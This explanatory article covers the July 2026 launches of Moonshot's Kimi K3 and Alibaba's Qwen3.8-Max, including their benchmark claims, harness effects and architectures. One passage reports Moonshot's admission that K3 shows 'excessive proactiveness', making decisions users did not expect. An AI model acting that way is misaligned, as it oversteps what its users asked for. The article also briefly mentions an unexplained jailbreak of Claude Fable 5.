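# Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max preview and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3: the Chinese model launches of July 2026

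## What happened in July 2026, and who was involved?

In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced very large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a given text. People use them for conversation, programming and office work. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, opened a trial version of Qwen3.8-Max on July 19. Both companies compared their models with American ones, mainly Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They also promised to let anyone download the models. Moonshot did so on July 27 and Alibaba in mid-August.

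### The companies and the American yardsticks

Moonshot AI, best known for its chatbot Kimi, was founded in 2023, according to Entrepreneur's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 Raises Stakes in China’s Open-Weight AI Race*. In May 2026 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion, Gordon (2026) reported in Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, and its financial adviser put its annual recurring revenue above $200 million. Its investors include Tencent, Meituan and its rival Alibaba. By June Moonshot was seeking another $2 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion, ahead of a possible listing in Hong Kong.

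American firms were already using Moonshot's earlier models. Gordon mentions the coding company Cursor, which used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and the delivery company DoorDash, whose technology chief said it gave "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. Thinking Machines, a US AI developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for Inkling, a model it released on July 15, the day before K3 came out.

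Alibaba's Qwen team develops a family of models that share its name. "Qwen3.8" is the generation and "Max" the largest size. For years the team published the smaller models for download and kept the Max models on Alibaba's own servers. *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article by Tencent's technology news desk on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, traces that split back to Qwen's first generation. Alibaba's promise in July to open up a Max model was therefore a change of practice.

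The first yardstick, Claude Fable 5, was released in June 2026 by the US company Anthropic. Anthropic based it on a stronger model, Mythos 5, which only a small number of enterprises could use, under a programme called Glasswing for finding and patching flaws in critical software. When Alibaba ranked its model "second only to Fable 5", it was therefore comparing it with the best model available to the public, not the best Anthropic had built.

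Fable 5 had also been off the market for part of June. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, that exposed the hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model. The US government responded with export controls on both models. *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, describes this as an abrupt withdrawal by the government. Gordon calls the controls temporary, and by July 16 was describing Fable 5 as the most advanced model widely available.

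GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model used for comparison, comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The US government had intervened in its release too, at first telling OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), calls Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the most powerful proprietary models and says K3 "still trails" them overall.

### Parameters, tokens and other terms

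Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their total is the usual measure of its size. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion. Reuters named DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion each, as the largest Chinese models before K3, although a Beijing News report of the launch also listed Baidu's Ernie 5.0 at 2.4 trillion. A Moonshot representative compared parameters to the connections between neurons in the brain and told the state-run Global Times that more of them "can raise the upper bound of capability" (Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3*). But a larger model does not necessarily rank higher, and Alibaba claimed second place in the world for Qwen3.8-Max, the smaller of the two.

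Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. Companies bill by the token. They also use tokens to measure a model's context window, which is how much material it can take in at once. K3's context window is one million tokens.

A model has open weights if anyone may download its parameters, also called weights, and run the model under the terms of a licence. News reports often call such models "open source", though a company can publish the weights while keeping its training data private. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are closed, which means customers send requests to a hosted service and can't download the weights.

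A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. Moonshot launched K3 with a table of more than thirty benchmark results, including several from tests it created itself.

A preview is an early build that a company lets people try while it is still working on the model. Scores and impressions from the July preview of Qwen may therefore not hold for the finished version that Alibaba launched two weeks later.

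### The order of events

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Alibaba releases Qwen3.7-Max |
| June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5; Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| July 16 | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 as a hosted service |
| July 17–20 | World AI Conference in Shanghai |
| July 19 | Alibaba opens Qwen3.8-Max-Preview to some paying users |
| July 27 | Moonshot publishes K3's weights and technical report |
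| August 3 | Alibaba launches the finished Qwen3.8-Max |
| August 12–13 | Alibaba publishes the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 |

The July launches were part of a series of Chinese model releases. Alibaba had released Qwen3.7-Max barely two months before it previewed the successor. In June, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had scored close to the best closed American models on benchmark tests. The Straits Times credits it with undermining a consensus among Western analysts that Chinese models were at least six months behind. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, was working on a model with 2.7 trillion parameters for release as early as the third quarter, and observers expected an update from DeepSeek. Even so, K3 arrived sooner than forecast. According to Gordon, analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

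People could use K3 from the first day on Kimi's website and apps, in Moonshot's coding tool, and through its API, which lets other companies' software call the model. They could not yet download it, but Moonshot promised to release the full weights by July 27 and said a technical report would follow on the model's design, training and tests. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned on launch day that K3 had been out for only hours, and that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might make it look better than it was.

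The World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event, opened in Shanghai the next day. It is part trade fair and part diplomatic meeting, and several government ministries host it jointly. President Xi Jinping was due to give the keynote speech. A preview by the state news agency, Xinhua's *Shanghai enters "AI moment" with upcoming 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), lists more than 1,100 companies and over 3,000 products and technologies, about 300 of them being shown for the first time anywhere. The conference gave Chinese developers good reason to release new models that week, and the organisers counted more than 260 large models making their debut there.

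Alibaba then announced its Qwen3.8 Max preview in a post on the social network X on Sunday, July 19, the third day of the conference. Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5* that the preview was open to subscribers of Alibaba's Token Plan and to users of Qoder and QoderWork, its platforms for AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps).

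SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that Alibaba's announcement included no benchmark scores, no comparison with Qwen3.7-Max on particular tasks, and no model card, the document in which developers normally describe a model and its test results. Alibaba had published a full set of results when it released Qwen3.7-Max in May. It said the new model's open weights would come "soon", but gave no date or licence terms. On July 19, outsiders had a parameter count, Alibaba's own ranking of the model, and a build that Alibaba described as "continuously evolving".

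Moonshot met its deadline by putting K3's weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, on July 27. It also released the technical report and some of the software it had used in training. The independent developer Willison (2026) noted that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the download was 1.56 terabytes.

A week later, on Monday, August 3, Alibaba launched the finished Qwen3.8-Max through its cloud service. This time the company published test results and more details of the model's design. Alibaba (2026) said in its announcement that it would release the weights "next week", and it did so in the middle of the following week. The downloadable model handles only text, according to its Qwen model card, while the hosted Qwen3.8-Max also accepts images and comes with built-in tools.

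Moonshot released K3's weights eleven days after launching the model. The wait for Qwen3.8's weights lasted more than three weeks after the preview, and during that time anyone who wanted to check the July claim had to use Alibaba's servers.

### Where the sources disagree

Fortune, Axios and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) date K3's launch to July 16, but Reuters dates it to July 17. The Global Times cites a WeChat post that Moonshot published on the 17th.

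Time zones explain part of this. Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York in summer, so Fortune's article, published at 9:10 p.m. on July 16 in New York, appeared on the morning of July 17 in China. But sources in Beijing also differ among themselves. The Beijing News reported that Moonshot launched K3 "late at night" on July 17, yet 千龙网 reprinted that report, as *月之暗面发布2.8万亿参数模型Kimi K3* (2026), at 11:20 that morning, so the phrase must refer to the night of July 16 to 17. The launch was probably close to midnight in Beijing, or around noon on July 16 in New York. July 16 is the safer date because it is correct in American time even if the launch came just after midnight in China.

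The same uncertainty explains why the gap between the launches is counted as either two or three days. The Qwen preview came out on July 19, and K3 on either July 16 or 17. If K3 came out around midnight, the actual gap was between two and three days, because the South China Morning Post had the Qwen story online by 9:20 on Sunday evening.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot's launch post and the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Gordon gave the figure as 2.7 trillion on the night of the launch, but Moonshot's is more reliable because the company built the model and later published the weights. The lower figure may come from confusion with a model MiniMax was developing, which Reuters had reported at 2.7 trillion.

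Sources differ on whether Qwen's weights were released on August 12 or August 13. The Qwen team's news log on the code-sharing site GitHub lists August 12, while the Tencent article gives August 13. The discrepancy again seems to come from timing around midnight. Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026) is time-stamped 00:22 on August 13, which fits an upload late on the 12th and an announcement just after midnight. The weights therefore came nine or ten days after the August 3 launch. Accounts that put them within a week of the launch are probably based on Alibaba's phrase "next week", which meant the following calendar week, not the next seven days.

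## How did each company rank its model against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol?

Moonshot AI ranked Kimi K3 third, writing that it "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but was "consistently outperforming other tested models". Those other models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Three days later, Alibaba ranked Qwen3.8 second, behind only Fable 5. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results that outsiders could examine, but Alibaba published none with its announcement, so they had to take its bolder claim on trust.

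### Moonshot's table

The table covers coding, tasks for AI agents, reasoning and knowledge, and vision. Higher scores are better on every test. K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored as follows on the eight coding tests.

| Coding test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| ProgramBench | 77.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
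| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| PostTrainBench | 36.6 | 41.4 | 34.6 |
| MLS-Bench | 48.3 | 49.9 | 46.2 |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 64.8 |

K3 beats Fable 5 on three of these tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on six. Its most striking win is on SWE Marathon, a test of long software engineering tasks, where it finished seven points above Fable 5 and three above Sol. On DeepSWE, which also tests software engineering, it came last of the three. The same count for the whole table gives this result:

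| Group | Tests | K3 ahead of Fable 5 | K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Agentic | 12 | 5 | 7 of 11 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision | 12 | 3, and 1 tie | 6, and 1 tie |
| All | 35 | 12, and 1 tie | 19 of 34, and 1 tie |

Only one of the blank cells in the launch table affects the count. The model card Moonshot AI later published with the weights shows no score for GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research.

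The concession was plainly right about Fable 5, which is ahead of K3 on 22 of the 35 rows. Fable 5 also has the top score of all six models on 20 rows, while K3 and Sol lead on seven each. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* similarly counts "about seven" first places for K3.

K3's weakest group is reasoning and knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists in many fields, K3 scored 43.5, against 53.3 for Fable 5 and 44.5 for Sol. All three did better with tools, but K3 still came last with 56, against 63 for Fable 5 and 58 for Sol. Opus 4.8 also beat K3 on both versions, and on five of the 35 rows in all. That makes "consistently" a slight exaggeration, though K3's lead over the second tier is clear enough.

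Moonshot's statement that K3 "still trails" fits the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol less well. K3 beats Sol in more rows of the table than it loses. It leads by almost ten points on FrontierSWE and by nine on WorldVQA, a vision test, while its largest loss on a percentage scale is 5.5 points, on DeepSWE. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* described the results more accurately, saying that the table put K3 behind Fable 5 and, "on some tests", behind Sol.

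Moonshot did not explain how it weighed the results. It may have given more weight to GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, on which K3 had an Elo rating of 1,668 against Sol's 1,748. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, an 80-point gap means that the stronger side wins about 61% of the pairings. Artificial Analysis, the independent company that runs GDPval-AA, also had K3 narrowly behind both American models on its general index. Moonshot also thought K3 was less pleasant to use than either rival, a reason for modesty that does not appear in the table.

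Counting rows is a crude way to rank models. Five tests take up two rows each, because Moonshot ran them with and without tools. A win by a tenth of a point also counts the same as a win by ten. Five of K3's twelve wins over Fable 5 are by less than one point, including a lead of 0.1 on SpreadsheetBench 2. Differences that small could easily disappear if someone ran the tests again, and the table gives no margins of error.

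### How the harness affects a score

A language model only produces text. To fix a bug in a program, it needs other software, called a harness, to show it the files, run the commands it writes and return the results. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with, for example, a command to run the program's tests. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps.

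The harness also determines what happens when the record of the work outgrows the context window. All of these choices can raise or lower a score, so an agentic benchmark measures the model and the harness together.

Developers train against the effect. In May 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* described how the Qwen team paired the same training task with many different harnesses and ways of checking the answer, to stop the model from learning shortcuts that work in only one set-up.

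Moonshot used three harnesses for its table: its own Kimi Code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. K3 ran in Kimi Code on six of the eight coding tests, and Sol ran in Codex wherever Moonshot tested it. This arrangement is defensible, since a maker's own harness probably suits its model best and many customers will use the two together. But K3's score includes whatever Kimi Code contributes, and, as The Decoder pointed out, the models did not all work under identical conditions.

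Two footnotes suggest that the harness contributes little. On DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent, the harness used for its entry on the test's official leaderboard. On Kimi Code Bench, it scored 72.9 in Kimi Code and, according to the later Moonshot AI model card, 73.7 in Claude Code, a rival's harness. Using the other harness's score would not change K3's place among the three models on either test. Differences this small still matter for close results. K3 leads Sol by 0.2 points on ProgramBench, the same as the gap between its two DeepSWE scores.

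K3's lead over Sol on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, depended on a harness setting. K3 scored 91.2 when the harness condensed the conversation each time it passed 300,000 tokens. When K3 used its full million-token window without condensing, it scored 90.4, the same score OpenAI had published for Sol. Moonshot put the higher score in the table and the lower one in a footnote. It said it took the condensing method from Anthropic's model cards.

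### Borrowed scores and refused requests

Moonshot took many of the rivals' scores from public leaderboards, the testing companies Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's own announcements. Moonshot therefore could not lower these scores by running the rival models badly. However, the testers may have used different settings, and a copied score can go out of date.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, the launch table gave Fable 5 a score of 84.6, the same as Opus 4.8. The later Moonshot AI card gives it 88.0. That cut K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3, so one of its three coding wins over Fable 5 became close to a draw.

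Other revisions moved K3 from just behind Sol to just ahead on two tests. Its score rose from 73.2 to 76.5 on Toolathlon, a test of using many software tools, and from 37.6 to 41.0 on APEX-Agents. The card also has 16 new rows, which follow the pattern of the launch table. K3 beats Sol on 11 of the 16, and Fable 5 on five of the 12 where Fable 5 has a score. One new row is OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, where K3 scored 58.3, well behind Fable 5 at 66.1 and Sol at 62.6.

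A more serious problem is that part of Fable 5's score may come from another model. Moonshot labelled Fable 5's column "with fallback". Anthropic's usage policy makes Fable 5 refuse some requests, for instance in cybersecurity, and Claude Code automatically passes those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The score is therefore a poor measure of Fable 5's own ability, though it fairly reflects what customers get for their money.

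The launch post mentioned the fallback but not how often it happened, which the model card reports for some tests. On SWE Marathon, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 35% of the tasks, and Moonshot AI acknowledged that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. The use of a different model is unlikely to explain the result by itself, because Opus 4.8 alone scored 40 on the same test, five points more than Fable 5 with fallback. Switching models partway through a long task may itself lower performance.

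Moonshot also ran an early branch of the SWE Marathon tasks, with the graphics-chip problems adjusted for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. This makes K3's most impressive win over Fable 5 one of the least reliable results in the table.

On Kimi Code Bench 2.0, Moonshot's own benchmark, Sol may have ranked below K3 only because it refused some tasks. Sol refused ten of the 80 tasks, while Fable 5 refused one and had 13 fallbacks. If Sol's refusals counted as failures and all tasks counted equally, its score of 64.8 would correspond to about 74 on the 70 tasks it attempted, slightly above both of K3's scores. Fable 5 ranked first despite its fallbacks.

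In-house benchmarks are open to suspicion because a company can choose tasks that suit its own model, or train the model on similar ones. Moonshot included three in the launch table: Kimi Code Bench, DECK-Bench and PerceptionBench, which tests basic visual perception. K3 came second on all three, behind Fable 5 on the first and behind Sol on the other two. Even so, K3 may have scored higher on them than it would on an independent test, and outsiders can't check that without the tasks.

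In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi objected to Moonshot's choice of effort setting, which controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. Moonshot ran K3 at "max" on every test, and thezvi argued that this typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol does on similar tests. In Moonshot's defence, the table shows Fable 5 and Sol at "max" too, and "max" was K3's default setting at launch, so customers got the version that Moonshot had tested. However, models set to "max" don't necessarily do equal amounts of work, and the table doesn't list the tokens or time they used.

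thezvi also noticed that the launch post had no cybersecurity benchmarks, a conspicuous gap at a time when hacking ability was the main worry about the strongest American models. Even so, the critic accepted that the results proved K3 "is for real" and expected them to overstate its relative abilities only modestly. That seems a reasonable reading. The faults in the table affect close results and the wins over Fable 5 more than they affect the general picture of a model near the top two.

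### Demonstrations and admitted limits

Much of Moonshot's launch post describes examples of K3 at work, but only one compares it with other models. In that test, five models each had up to 24 hours to speed up four kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip. Moonshot reported that K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and did substantially better than Sol, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A third party ran Fable 5 on this test, again with possible fallbacks.

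Moonshot's other demonstrations did not compare K3 with a rival model. In one, K3 spent 48 hours designing a chip to run a very small language model, and the chip produced more than 8,700 tokens a second in simulation. In another, K3 took about two hours to reproduce a set of known relations in computational astrophysics, checking more than 20 papers and writing over 3,000 lines of code. Moonshot estimated that an experienced researcher would need one to two weeks. Moonshot chose these examples, and they are little help in ranking K3 because Fable 5 or Sol might have done the same work as well or better.

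The post ended with three limitations. Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, called it "unusually candid" about the remaining gap.

A company that plugs K3 into its existing software may get worse results than the table suggests. K3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Moonshot AI trained it to expect all of its earlier reasoning to stay in the conversation, but some harnesses keep only the answers. The Moonshot AI model card gives the example of a user who asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its reasoning and gives the user the first three. If the user then asks for the other two, K3 can answer correctly only if the harness has sent its reasoning back. Moonshot AI warned that without the full history the quality of K3's work "may become highly unstable", and that the same can happen when a user switches to K3 in the middle of a session with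 another model. It recommended Kimi Code or another harness with proven compatibility.

Moonshot also listed "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation. It trained K3 mainly for long, difficult tasks, and the model may make decisions the user did not expect when it meets a small obstacle or an unclear instruction. Moonshot advised customers who need an agent to stay within fixed bounds to write them into its standing instructions. Many benchmarks would not reveal this fault because they check only the finished work.

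The last limitation Moonshot listed was "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave no measurements or examples. The "still trails" sentence concerns the same two models, and the admitted gap may help explain why the company ranked K3 below Sol despite the row count.

### Alibaba's post, phrase by phrase

The central sentence of Alibaba's post on X, as Feng quoted it, has three parts.

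Alibaba began by calling Qwen3.8 "one of the most powerful models available today". This is a weak claim because it doesn't give the model a specific rank, and it excludes Anthropic's Mythos 5, which has restricted access.

Alibaba also described the model as "comparable to leading frontier AI models", but did not name those models or give the basis for the comparison. The description would fit even a fifth-place model, because a model can be comparable to the leaders and still be somewhat worse than all of them.

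The sentence ended with a much stronger claim, that the model was "second only to Fable 5". This implies that Qwen3.8 was better than both GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model, and Kimi K3, Alibaba's main domestic rival that week. Alibaba named neither, so it made the claim without inviting a direct comparison. Combined with Moonshot's concession, the claim ranks the four models in the order Fable 5, Qwen3.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, K3. Nobody had published a test that put them in that order.

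Alibaba also did not say what Qwen3.8 was second at. This matters because a model's rank depends on which test is used, or on how several are combined. In Moonshot's table, Fable 5 comes fourth on SWE Marathon, second on DeepSWE and first on Humanity's Last Exam. Qwen3.8's rank also varied on Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the finished Qwen3.8-Max debuted there second only to Fable 5 in vision but fourth in web development, where K3 ranked higher.

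The claim also implied a large jump. That same weekend, Nathan Lambert ranked AI developers by their best models, putting Moonshot third and Alibaba, judged on Qwen3.7-Max, eighth. He wrote in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* that Qwen3.8 might turn out to be behind K3 on benchmarks. Moving from eighth place to second in two months was possible, given the pace of the field and the size of the new model, but the claim needed evidence.

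Alibaba's other statements were much more guarded than its claim that the model ranked second in the world. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* reported that, according to Alibaba, the model "should" outperform Qwen3.7-Max, especially in coding, data analysis and office work. Shuai Bai, one of the developers, described it as the team's first model with more than a trillion parameters that could also handle images, video and documents.

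Feng's story, one of the early reports, appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Feng attributed the ranking to Alibaba in both the headline and the text, but the article is not independent evidence for the claim, and neither are the many later reports that repeated the phrase.

### What Alibaba left out

SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claims it’s second only to Claude Fable 5* (2026) noted that, besides the scores and model card, Alibaba had left out the number of active parameters, which are those the model uses to process a single token. That number is a better guide than the total to how much computing power each answer takes. Alibaba also gave no date or licence for the weights, so businesses could not tell when, or on what terms, they could run the model themselves.

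Moonshot's launch post also had gaps. It gave a deadline for releasing the weights but not the licence terms or the number of active parameters. thezvi estimated about 50 billion active parameters from the details Moonshot provided, and the later Moonshot AI card listed 104 billion. The two companies differed most over test results, which any claim about rank depends on.

Alibaba could perhaps be excused for not publishing scores, since the preview was still changing and they might soon have been out of date, but so might its claim to second place. Competition is a more likely explanation for the haste. The Decoder thought Alibaba was probably trying, at least in part, to disrupt K3's momentum while people could use K3 only through Moonshot's own services and curiosity was bringing the start-up customers.

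By contrast, when Alibaba Cloud introduced Qwen3.7-Max two months earlier, in May, it published a long table of scores that named the rivals. The company also described the conditions of many tests, down to the time limits and the memory of the machines. The table included tests on which Qwen3.7-Max did not come first. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, it scored 80.4, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 80.6. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 92.4, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 91.3.

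That table had the same kinds of weakness as Moonshot's. Alibaba used several in-house benchmarks, ran some coding tests in an internal harness and corrected tasks it considered faulty in one public benchmark, although it tested the rival models on the corrected version too. It highlighted a 35-hour run in which Qwen3.7-Max rewrote a kernel for a type of chip absent from its training and made it ten times as fast as the standard version. In the same test, GLM-5.1 made the kernel 7.3 times as fast and Moonshot's K2.6 made it five times as fast. Alibaba did publish its result, its method and the competitors it tested, but *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* objected that this was an internal test which no independent benchmark had yet confirmed.

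In May the company did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data. In July it announced the size but withheld the scores until it launched the finished model in August.

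## What did 2.8 trillion and 2.4 trillion parameters mean in practice?

The two totals mainly determined how much memory the models needed, and were a much poorer guide to speed or ability. Both models use only about 4% of their parameters on any one token, roughly 104 billion in Kimi K3 and 95 billion in Qwen3.8-Max. But a computer running either model has to keep all the parameters ready, because the next token may need different ones.

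After the July preview, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how recent models gain access to earlier text, still listed the design of Qwen's attention layers as undisclosed. The model card for the downloadable version disclosed that design in August.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer handles one token

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. It then processes the token by itself, and this is where a mixture of experts comes in. Instead of one large network, the layer has hundreds of small ones, the experts. In K3 a token goes through these steps:

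1. A small network called the router gives each of the layer's 896 experts a score for this token.
2. The layer keeps the 16 experts with the highest scores and skips the other 880.
3. Each of the 16 processes the vector separately.
4. The layer multiplies each result by a weight based on the expert's score and adds the results together.
5. It also adds the output of two shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores.

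K3 repeats this in 92 of its 93 layers, with different experts in each. Any specialisation among the experts develops during training, without anyone assigning them subjects.

| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Active parameters | 104 billion (3.7%) | 95 billion (4.0%) |
| Layers | 93 | 92 |
| Experts the router can choose from, per layer | 896 | 512 |
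| Experts it chooses for each token | 16 | 10 |
| Shared experts | 2 | 1 |
| Linear-attention layers | 69 | 69 |
| Full-attention layers | 24 | 23 |

The dimensions on Moonshot AI's model card imply that about 98% of K3's parameters are in its experts. Each layer has 896 experts, and each expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. Across 92 layers, the experts hold 2.72 trillion parameters. Each token uses 16 experts per layer, which together hold 49 billion parameters. The other 55 billion active parameters are in parts that every token passes through, such as the attention layers and the shared experts. K3 therefore uses under 2% of the 896 experts in each layer but 3.7% of its total parameters.

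The same calculation for Qwen, assuming the usual three weight matrices per expert, gives 2.37 trillion parameters in the experts, of which 46 billion are used for each token. Nearly all of K3's extra size is therefore in experts that are not used for a given token. K3 is 17% larger than Qwen but does only about a tenth more arithmetic per token, not counting the extra computation that attention requires on long texts.

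Other large models use far fewer parameters per token. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on K3's predecessor, gives 32 billion active parameters out of one trillion. DeepSeek's V4-Pro activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

Moonshot could include so many experts partly because K3 compresses each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the chosen experts. It expands their combined result afterwards, and the shared experts still get the full vector. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that the compression reduces the traffic between chips, which otherwise grows with the number of active experts. A router can also come to send too many tokens to a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Moonshot countered this with a method it calls Quantile Balancing, which uses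 the distribution of the router's scores to spread tokens across the experts.

### Why most layers use linear attention

In a full-attention layer, each new token produces a query, which the layer compares with a key for every earlier token. The better a key matches, the more the layer draws on the value stored with it. The model caches these keys and values to avoid recomputing them. Doubling the text's length doubles the cache and roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons, so a million tokens requires a great deal of memory and computation.

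Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. K3 has 96 parallel units, called heads, in each linear-attention layer, and each head's memory is a grid of 128 by 128 numbers, as *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes. The layer stores a token by changing the numbers in the grid, and looks something up by multiplying the grid by the query. Both steps take the same amount of computation for the millionth token as for the hundredth.

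The drawback is that a small grid cannot hold everything. A head of this size can keep at most 128 associations between keys and values fully separate, and after that they start to interfere with one another. The layer therefore has to be good at forgetting. Qwen3.8 uses a method called Gated DeltaNet, from Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*. It combines two earlier ideas: fading the whole memory, which cannot single out one stale item, and correcting one item at a time, which cannot clear out a lot of old material quickly. In the notation of *SWGDN* (2026), a later paper that builds on the method, the update has two steps:

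S′ₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁

Sₜ = S′ₜ + βₜ (vₜ − S′ₜ kₜ) kₜᵀ

Here Sₜ₋₁ is the memory before token t, and kₜ and vₜ are the token's key and value. The first line multiplies the old memory by a factor αₜ between 0 and 1, which fades it. In the second line, S′ₜkₜ is what the faded memory returns for the new key, and the bracket is the difference between that and vₜ, the value it should return. The layer corrects a fraction βₜ of that difference. For example, if the faded memory returns 3 for a key of length one, the new value is 5 and βₜ is one half, the updated memory will return 4 for that key. The model computes αₜ and βₜ for each token, so it can clear the memory when the subject changes and preserve it when nothing needs to be removed.

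K3 uses a variant called Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced in an earlier and much smaller Moonshot model. It changes only the first line:

S′ₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ)

The factor αₜ is now a list of 128 numbers, one for each channel (coordinate) of the key. Each channel fades at its own rate, so the layer can keep some kinds of information while discarding others. If all 128 rates are equal, the rule reduces to Gated DeltaNet. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that the layer is still limited by using a single number, βₜ, to control both how much old content it removes and how much new content it writes.

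Moonshot's evidence for the change comes partly from very small models. *Kimi Linear* reports that two-layer models learned tasks such as repeating a random sequence backwards much faster with Kimi Delta Attention than with Gated DeltaNet.

Neither method is reliable enough to use alone. Yang and colleagues hid a number in a text and asked a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters to find it. The model was right every time in texts of about 1,000 tokens, but only 30% of the time at 8,000. Moonshot and Alibaba therefore kept a full-attention layer after every three linear ones, so that their models can still look up an exact earlier token. K3 has an additional full-attention layer at the top of the stack.

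Moonshot chose the ratio by experiment. The *Kimi Linear* team trained small models with the same amount of computing and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On new text, three linear layers to one full layer gave 5.65, one to one gave 5.66, seven to one gave 5.70 and fifteen to one gave 5.82. Full attention alone gave 5.77, worse than most of the mixtures. The differences are small, and three to one is better than one to one mostly because it costs less to run. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang et al., 2025), a paper from outside Moonshot, similarly recommended between three and six linear layers for each full one. Alibaba had already used roughly three to one in Qwen3.5, whose design Qwen3.8 follows.

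### What the mixture saves on long inputs

Only about a quarter of the layers in each model have a cache that grows with the text, so the cache is about a quarter of the size it would otherwise be. Zhang and colleagues reported the same saving for Kimi Linear, up to 75%, and said the model produced text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Moonshot AI claimed up to 6.3 times for K3. Both speeds are the company's own figures for very long inputs, and short questions gain much less.

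According to K3's configuration file, each full-attention layer stores about 512 numbers per token, so the model's 24 full-attention layers need roughly 13 billion numbers for a full million-token window. If all 93 layers used full attention, they would need about 50 billion. The other 69 layers are linear and need only 109 million in total, regardless of text length. Qwen's full-attention layers compress their keys and values less and each store 2,048 numbers per token, or about 48 billion in total at a million tokens. The downloadable Qwen model handles 262,144 tokens by default, but users can extend this to about a million.

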